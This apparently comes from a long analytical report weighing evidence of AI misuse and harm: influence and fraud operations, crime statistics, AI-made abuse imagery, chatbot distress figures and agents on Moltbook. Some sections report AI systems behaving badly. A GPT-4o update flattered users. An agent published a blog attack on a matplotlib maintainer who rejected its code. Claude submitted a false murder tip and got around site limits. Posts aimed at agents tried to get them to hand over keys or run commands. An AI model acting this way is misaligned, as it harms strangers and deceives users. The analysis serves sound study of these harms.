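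The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT for more of its public work. Its operators invented seven Western journalists, polished their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and wrote emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the work looked like that of a commercial contractor but could not say who was behind it.

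In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described how accounts in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website looked scholarly because it contained real scholarship copied from other sources. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that advertised the site. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3. The institute rejects the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post.

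### Does distribution matter more than the writing?

OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that an operation's success seemed to depend less on AI-written content itself than on the popularity of the accounts that posted it or the advertising behind it. Its clearest evidence comes from an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views and another had 57.

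The account with the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the account with the least-viewed tweet, which had 827. Its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts explain much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. X's ranking may have spread the popular account's tweet further, or that tweet may have been better.

A model wrote all six tweets, so the comparison doesn't show whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse on the same accounts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign human-written and AI-written messages to the accounts.

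"Bogus Bylines" offers a second comparison, since the same operators both placed articles and posted social media comments. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The difference partly reflects how the categories are defined, because any article in an established outlet can qualify for Category 4. According to Johnson, the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and it is unclear how many more readers they reached than the social media comments did.

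In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast the operation's content every day on FM. Anthropic put the operation in Category 4 and found that, across its cases, content reached the most real people when state media carried it. The French agency also used Anthropic's models, producing thousands of articles for its 70 sites, but it had no station with regular listeners.

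Operators can also pay to have their material published. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operator, probably Chinese, whose articles appeared on news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. One site labelled its article "sponsored".

These cases support a limited version of OpenAI's conclusion, that an operator can use a model to write as much as they want and still not attract an audience. But a model can also help an operator reach readers. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to win over editors, who then gave them access to readers. One convincing email to an editor may help a campaign more than 10,000 comments written by the same model.

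### Romance scams

OpenAI divides scams into three steps, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). Its February 2026 report uses these steps to describe "Date Bait", a scam very likely run from Cambodia that targeted men in Indonesia.

- **Contact.** ChatGPT wrote advertisements for an invented dating and escort service, Klub Romantis. The scammers paid social media companies to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A link led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to Telegram.
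- **Emotion.** On Telegram, automated software and people using ChatGPT kept up the flirtation, then offered access to dating platforms full of invented women. AI-written announcements congratulated imaginary customers on their prizes. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each man to complete a series of "missions", each costing more than the last.
- **Payment.** The scammers finished by inventing fees for as much as they thought a victim could pay. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early 2026 exchange rates it was about $1,200. Once a victim had paid the maximum, the scammers blocked him.

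Judging by their messages, the scammers appear to have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Workers had some reason to exaggerate to their supervisors, but the gang also used these records to decide whom to press for money, so it had reason to keep them roughly accurate.

AI handled more of the conversation here than in most of the influence operations. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. This may have mattered as much as the chatbot, because a gang would otherwise need bilingual staff. People still managed the victims and collected payments through banks and digital wallets. Insiders similarly told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over when money is at stake, though the mentors in "Date Bait" also used a model.

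Anthropic's September report includes a similar kind of front, a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users.

Another Cambodian operation in OpenAI's report targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its scammers posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They most often used ChatGPT to translate their messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. The FBI has issued a public warning about this scam, so there is evidence of it beyond the scammers' own chats.

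### Break-ins

In Anthropic's cyber cases, AI often carried out large parts of the attack. Several of the most damaging cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. At one technology company, they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

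| Attacker | Outcome | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliate | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all of the work |
| ShinyHunters affiliate | Took data from thousands of customers of another software company | Helped the attacker understand the systems and build tools |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations; took about 140,000 records from one, including people's political opinions | Ran much of the campaign with little supervision |
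| Russian espionage group | Took emails from at least eight organisations | Automated most steps, while a person chose each target |

More automation did not mean more harm in these cases. Of the two attacks on software companies, the one in which AI did less affected far more organisations. Anthropic makes the same point and says people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly lets a few people attack more targets at once, and faster. In one theft, the attackers went from first access to removing data in bulk within hours.

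People still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it, unlike in the cases where agents broke into systems without being told to.

Some break-ins also led to the misuse of accounts. The Russian group hijacked WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A Russian-speaking criminal automated the process of opening accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the accounts for later use. If such methods spread, identity checks will do less to limit the supply of accounts.

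Attackers also stole access to AI models, leaving the owners to pay for the attackers' use. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's access, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's access for about three weeks.

### How companies judge uplift

Anthropic judges uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It is hard to estimate the harm the actor would have done without AI, because nobody can observe it. If a gang robs 30 companies in a year with AI and would have robbed 10 without it, the uplift is 20 companies, but a case report can list only the 30 that were robbed.

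Companies rely on their investigators' judgement of what the same work used to require. Anthropic says several of the hacking campaigns it reported would once have needed teams of skilled people. This is plausible for the lone activist, who also built a search tool that could expose the supporters of a political movement by name. It is less clear for ShinyHunters, which was already known for large thefts. None of the cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Speed increases the harm only if a slower attacker would have been caught or would have reached fewer victims.

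OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described more modest gains, finding that abusers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Anthropic's hacking cases from 2026 go further, perhaps because models had improved and perhaps because a model can carry out an entire break-in on a computer, whereas an influence operation still needs an audience.

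Using a commercial model can also expose an operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian staff had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. Using ChatGPT to edit progress reports also helped expose the Chinese official. If either had done this work without AI, OpenAI might never have learned of their operation.

The rise from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 is weak evidence of growing uplift from AI. "Dark Clark" reached Category 5 mostly by using forged emails, paid researchers and old national grievances, and it used AI for clerical work.

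### What the companies miss

An AI company can directly observe only what happens on its own models. Anthropic says that once an operation goes live, it has to rely on public sources and other companies to follow it. It often catches operations that are still being prepared, so the ones it reports may look less effective than those it missed. Abusers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in a company's reports unless they also use its models, as the Chinese official did.

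AI companies choose the most notable cases to publish, which makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. They also miss the most careful operators, which has the opposite effect. The number of published cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because the companies do not say how many cases they left out.

Operators' own figures usually overstate their results. Misleading calculations in the Iranian operation's internal reports made its campaigns look more effective, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. In Malaysia, a company selling election manipulation had a dashboard that showed millions of likes and views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify the numbers. The company's roughly 1,000 fake accounts were also built to produce artificial views, so even accurate numbers would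 not have measured a real audience.

AI companies have a stake in some of the cases they report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres and a related cluster of accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI called the targeting significant, although it found no meaningful spread. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* notes that the company itself put the campaign in Category 1, a low rating. That rating is to OpenAI's credit, but a firm without data centres to defend might have given the campaign less attention.

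Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. In its February report, OpenAI doubted that "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose pro-Russian articles had appeared on African news sites, existed. Vanguard reports that a separate investigation by the organisation CfA found that the identity was fictitious and traced the profile photographs to a man in St Petersburg. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that at least three experts whom the Burke Institute listed as affiliates had never heard of the institute. These checks make it much more likely that the fronts were fake, but they don't show how many people believed what the fronts published.

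## Statistics and incident records on fraud, sexual images and chatbot harm

If AI is increasing harm on a large scale, the effect should appear in the totals that police forces, charities and regulators collect, as well as in companies' case reports. But most of these totals count losses, images or complaints without recording whether AI was involved. This omission matters less where AI's role is already clear, as with the sexualised images that spread on X in January 2026, than in fraud, where most victims cannot tell whether AI generated the messages they received.

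### Fraud losses before and after ChatGPT

Americans can report internet crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in reported losses. Fraud accounted for about 85% of those losses.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
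| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it can explain almost none of the losses before then. Losses grew by about 38% a year between 2015 and 2022, and by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The increase in dollars was larger in the later period, at $10.6 billion in three years compared with $9.2 billion in the previous seven.

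Any estimate of AI's effect depends on what would have happened without it. If losses had kept growing by 38% a year, they would have reached about $27 billion in 2025, and the actual figure would look like an improvement. If they had kept rising by about $3 billion a year, as they did between 2020 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion. The actual figure was $1.4 billion higher than that, which could be due to AI or to anything else that changed after 2022. The totals alone are not enough to determine which projection is better.

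Since 2020, complaints have risen by 27% and losses have risen fivefold, so the average complaint now involves much more money. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports that complaints fell slightly in 2024. It gives an average loss per victim of $19,372 for that year, but that figure is total losses divided by all complaints. Only about 256,000 complaints involved an actual loss, and the average loss among those was about $65,000.

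AI could help explain larger losses, since a model can keep up a long and convincing conversation, but there are other explanations. More than half of the money lost in 2025 was in complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, which victims can send in large amounts without a bank that might reverse the payment. Many investment frauds come from compounds in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers, and forced labour also makes long conversations cheap. The pandemic also brought a sharp rise in reports of internet fraud, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

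### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025, so its figures can't show a trend yet. It recorded 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

The category covers any complaint that mentions AI. It would include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot", even if people wrote every message, but leave out someone who spent months writing to a model without suspecting it was AI. The $893 million could therefore be higher or lower than the losses in which AI played a part.

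Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Because total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true of some victims, but the same gap could exist because most of the fraudsters used no AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it is not a reliable measure of uplift. Investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 when the victim mentioned AI and $117,000 when they did not. For romance and similar frauds, the average was lower when the victim mentioned AI ($30,400, compared with $40,100 for all such complaints).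 People who lose a lot may also write more detailed complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

### Unreported fraud

AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, points out that the FBI's figures probably cover only a fraction of losses, because many victims never report fraud. The headline figure in TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) is about seven times the reported losses.

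Under-reporting would not distort the trend if the share of losses that people report stayed the same. But

reported losses = true losses × share reported

so a change in either one changes the total. Suppose true losses stayed at $150 billion and the share reported rose from 11% to 14%. Reported losses would go from $16.5 billion to $21 billion, roughly the rise between 2024 and 2025, without any increase in fraud. An FBI agent, Keith Custer, says in WMAR's *You're on a hit list* that some of the doubling in losses over three years "may be new reporting".

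Some of the detailed figures suggest changes in how people report crimes or how the FBI sorts them. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, but the amount of phishing older Americans received is unlikely to have grown 17-fold in that time.

Australia's reported losses, by contrast, fell by about a third as generative AI spread. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, which combines reports from several organisations, recorded A$3.1 billion in scam losses in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Fraudsters who targeted Australians had access to the same models as everyone else, but the government, banks and phone companies were also working harder to block scams in those years. The fall shows that reported losses need not rise as AI spreads, although they might have fallen further without AI.

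### Counting AI-made abuse images

The most widely quoted figures on images of child sexual abuse come from two organisations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from technology companies and the public in the United States. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, employs analysts who assess material and work to have it removed.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports were not about AI-made images.

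| Reports linked to generative AI in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Submitted by Amazon's AI services, with nothing investigators could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who gave an AI tool an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse material with a prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
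| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

The form that companies use to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon ticked this box on 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known images of real victims, and said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. But *The New York Times* had reported the total as a flood of AI-made images, and politicians repeated the claim. It took about six months for Bloomberg's reporters to find out what the reports were.

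Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse images. In The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a spokesperson says the company deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The average number of reports from its AI division rose from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day, a small case of flooding caused by caution and bad form design.

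Excluding Amazon's submissions leaves between 330,000 and 400,000 reports, depending on rounding. That is still roughly five to six times the 2024 total, but less than 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* gives for 2025.

The box on the form covers a lot of material that AI did not make, and companies also leave most AI-made files unlabelled. Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that sent in reports labelled just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000.

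The IWF's figures are smaller and more reliable, because analysts have looked at each item. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025. That is 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of 26,385%, which is so large mainly because the starting number was tiny.

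Together, these figures imply that still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) then reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Because the numbers vary this much, a single year's change is a poor guide to the trend. The move to video is clearer, and it has made the material worse. Analysts placed 65% of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

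AI-made material is still a small share of what the IWF finds. According to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), 491 reports contained it in 2025, up from 193 the year before. That is about 0.16% of the 311,610 confirmed reports in the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. The true share may be higher, because analysts can sometimes identify an AI image only when they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. An equally realistic image of a child they do not know could pass for a photograph.

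The number of images is also a poor measure of the number of children harmed, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made material identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, 420 children asked for help in the first half of 2026 with sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

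### Grok on X

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any photo on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Users could also reply to a photo, name Grok and type what they wanted changed. Many asked it to undress women or put them in tiny bikinis, and some chose pictures of children. The edits did not require permission from the people in the photos, and Grok posted the results publicly, often below the original.

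The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted, found that about 65% were sexualised, and applied that share to the total.

The sample is large enough that sampling error on the main estimate of 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an AI-made picture adds uncertainty.

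CCDH's definition matters more than the sampling error. CCDH counted realistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as more explicit ones. It did not examine the requests, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photo without consent and how many showed an invented person. *The New York Times* counted only sexualised images of women and reached a lower figure, at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million over nine days. Even if only one in ten of those showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images.

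AI's role is much clearer here than in fraud, because Grok made every image in the count. Some users would otherwise have gone to existing "nudify" apps, but probably not on this scale. According to *The New York Times*, Grok had posted only about 312,000 images of any kind in the nine days before the surge.

Grok's place on X helps to explain the difference. Someone who uses a separate nudify app has to find it, upload a photo, save the result and post it on a site that may remove it. On X, one public request replaced all these steps. The image appeared where the woman and her followers were likely to see it, and other users could see how easy it was and copy the request. Distribution usually takes the most effort in an abuse operation, but here Grok posted the images itself, so the abusers did not need fake accounts.

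The same arrangement meant that one company could stop most of it. On 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to request images in replies, although other users could still make images elsewhere on the service. Five days later, X said it had blocked everyone on the platform from using Grok to put real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month.

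These changes reduced what Grok posted in public more than what it would generate. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, even though the reporters often said the person in the photo had not consented. An image made in private can still be used for blackmail, but its maker has to find a way to spread it.

### How a small failure rate reaches many people

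A chatbot that rarely gives a dangerous answer can still give a great many of them if enough people use it. The number of people harmed in a week is roughly

N × d × f × h

where N is the number of users, d is the share who are in danger, f is the chance that the chatbot answers such a person badly, and h is the chance that a bad answer leads to harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered just over 800 million at the time.

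| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the figures together could count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in method could alter the estimates a lot.

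OpenAI also gave some evidence about the failure rate, f. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of its GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. If 1.2 million people each received one answer a week, a failure rate of 9% would mean 108,000 poor answers a week. That is probably too high, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, but even a failure rate of 1% would mean 12,000. What counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

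The calculation lacks a value for h, so it gives only the number of poor answers, which may be far larger than the number of people harmed. It also leaves out people whom the chatbot helps, perhaps by persuading them to call a friend or a crisis line.

OpenAI's figures describe people who brought their distress to ChatGPT, and most of them might have been just as distressed without it. According to the World Health Organization, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. Among 800 million people with an average risk, about 72,000 would die in a year, or 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. Those deaths would make the news, but they would not show that the chatbot had contributed.

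ChatGPT could still have an effect that would be hard to see in national statistics. If it raised or lowered the risk among its users by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year.

Incident databases cannot fill the gap. The AI Incident Database draws its cases largely from news reports, and Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new ones in 2024, up 56% from the year before. But one entry can cover a single wrong answer or an episode like Grok's, which involved millions of images. Entries may also rise only because journalists have become more interested in AI.

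### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

Comparing users before and after a chatbot changes gives better evidence of whether it causes distress than counting distressed users, because the users stay much the same while the model's behaviour changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

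OpenAI traced much of the problem to a training reward it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree. Feeds ranked by engagement have a similar weakness.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

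The episode shows that a routine update can change how a chatbot responds to hundreds of millions of people within days. It is weaker evidence of how many people were harmed, because OpenAI's account covers the model's replies and whether users liked them. OpenAI could learn more from its trials if it gave a new version to a random group of users first and compared how often they and other users later showed signs of a crisis. This comparison would miss people who stop using ChatGPT, and detecting a rare harm would require a very large trial.

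### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. Their main allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

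These are allegations, and people bring lawsuits over the worst cases they can find, so the number of suits cannot show how common the harm is. Unlike statistics, though, a lawsuit can reveal the full record of what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, often over months.

Such a record can help to separate harm that a chatbot caused from distress that already existed. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been suicidal for years, it urges him to call a crisis line, and he later dies. The chatbot probably did not cause his distress. Now suppose a woman with no history of delusions asks about a physics idea, and the chatbot tells her for weeks that she has made a discovery the authorities want to hide. If she gives up her job to pursue it, the case for causation is much stronger. Many real cases probably fall between these two, because the person was already unwell and the chatbot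 made things worse.

In the best-known private suit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI has argued in court that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims could all be true, which makes such cases hard to judge. A chatbot that gives good advice 100 times can still do serious harm with a few bad answers, and those answers may most affect people who were already at risk.

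The states' main claim may be easier to prove than the private claims because it depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. A court could find that the company misled parents about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. Such a ruling would matter for regulation but add little evidence about harm.

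## Observations of AI agents acting with little supervision

The chatbots in those lawsuits answered people who had chosen to write to them. An agent can also affect strangers who never used it, sometimes without its owner asking for that. Several detailed records of such agents that appeared in 2026 help show whether agents have caused harm that nobody told them to cause, and how far they are from what a takeover would require.

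### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. More than 150,000 registered within 72 hours. They appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion based on crustaceans and write manifestos against humanity. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that runs a model only every few hours to read and perhaps post. Each agent's owner writes files that set its personality, interests and rules.

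Moltbook did little to keep humans out. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's key could post in its name, so a post was not necessarily something an agent had decided to write.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days and used a model to classify them, looking for harmful content.

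| Class | Share of posts | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 81.7% | Ordinary discussion |
| Manipulative | 12.9% | False urgency, flattery, appeals to fear |
| Toxic | 3.7% | Insults, harassment, hate speech |
| Malicious | 1.5% | Scams, attempts to steal login keys, harmful commands |
| Harmful, but not classified further | 0.2% | |

The model classified 18.28% of posts as harmful. Most of these were in the manipulative class, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often, and 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. Only about 5% of posts were classified as toxic or malicious.

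Many of the 3,378 malicious posts 10a Labs found were aimed at other agents and contained instructions to hand over keys, install software or run commands on their owners' computers. Such posts are dangerous because an agent may treat text it reads as an instruction. However, 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed, so the figure is a count of attempts.

10a Labs did not generally try to distinguish people from agents, because it considered a malicious instruction dangerous whoever posts it. It did trace two spam campaigns to two accounts with similar names, probably run by one person. They produced 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the model classed all of these as harmful, one operator probably wrote about 17% of the harmful posts in the study.

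Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate people from agents by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent by hand will do so irregularly. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account with gaps between posts of 4, 5, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.1, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

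The method measures how regularly an account posts, which is not quite the same as autonomy. An agent that woke every four hours but posted only one time in five, at random, would score about 0.9 and count as unclear, even if no person ever intervened. A spammer's script that posted every hour would count as autonomous.

Li's main check on the method uses a security shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as a sign that people returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a high autonomous share over the next three days to scheduled agents returning before people did, and counts that as support for the method too. The paper also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but its dates imply about 68, and 10a Labs recorded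 posts after the closing time Li gives.

The paper also traced six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because Li could classify only four of the six original accounts by timing. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four chosen at random would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which is stronger evidence, although the theme might have lost popularity anyway.

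The evidence of bot farming is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main part of Li's data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together.

Both studies conclude that people were behind the slogan "No more humans" on the site. 10a Labs counted 5,295 posts containing it, all from two spam accounts, and Li found that all 118 posts in one cluster of them came from accounts with very irregular timing. The studies are not fully independent, since 10a Labs cites Li when it attributes the spam to one operator. But sudden agreement among agents is an unlikely explanation for thousands of identical posts in a minute.

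The agents also showed little sign of the coordination that a takeover by many AIs would require. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. The true figure is probably higher, because Li had only 11.6% of the site's comments and would have missed many replies. Still, Moltbook is mainly evidence that a few people can flood a site built for agents, much as they do on human social networks.

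### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a library that many scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated that he felt threatened. It later posted an apology.

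It was unclear at first whether a person had written the attack. Shambaugh examined the agent's public activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the post about eight hours in. This reasoning is much like Li's and has the same weakness, since a person could have stepped in once during those 59 hours. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared.

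If that is true, this is a clear case of an agent harming a stranger without being told to. But the owner contributed to the harm. The agent's personality file contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it thought it was right. With those instructions, access to a blog and nobody checking its posts, an agent could turn a rejected proposal into a public quarrel without having an aim of its own.

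The harm was small, partly because Shambaugh could answer publicly and many people took his side. Someone without a technical background or an audience might have fared much worse. The agent researched and wrote about one person over one rejected proposal, which few human contributors would bother to do. If thousands of owners ran agents like this, maintainers who already struggle with AI-written reports would also have to consider what each rejection might provoke.

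### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. The review groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

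The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that the sender recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect.

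The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model may therefore not have broken any explicit rule. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. On that reading the tip was an accident, but a detective who received it could not have known that.

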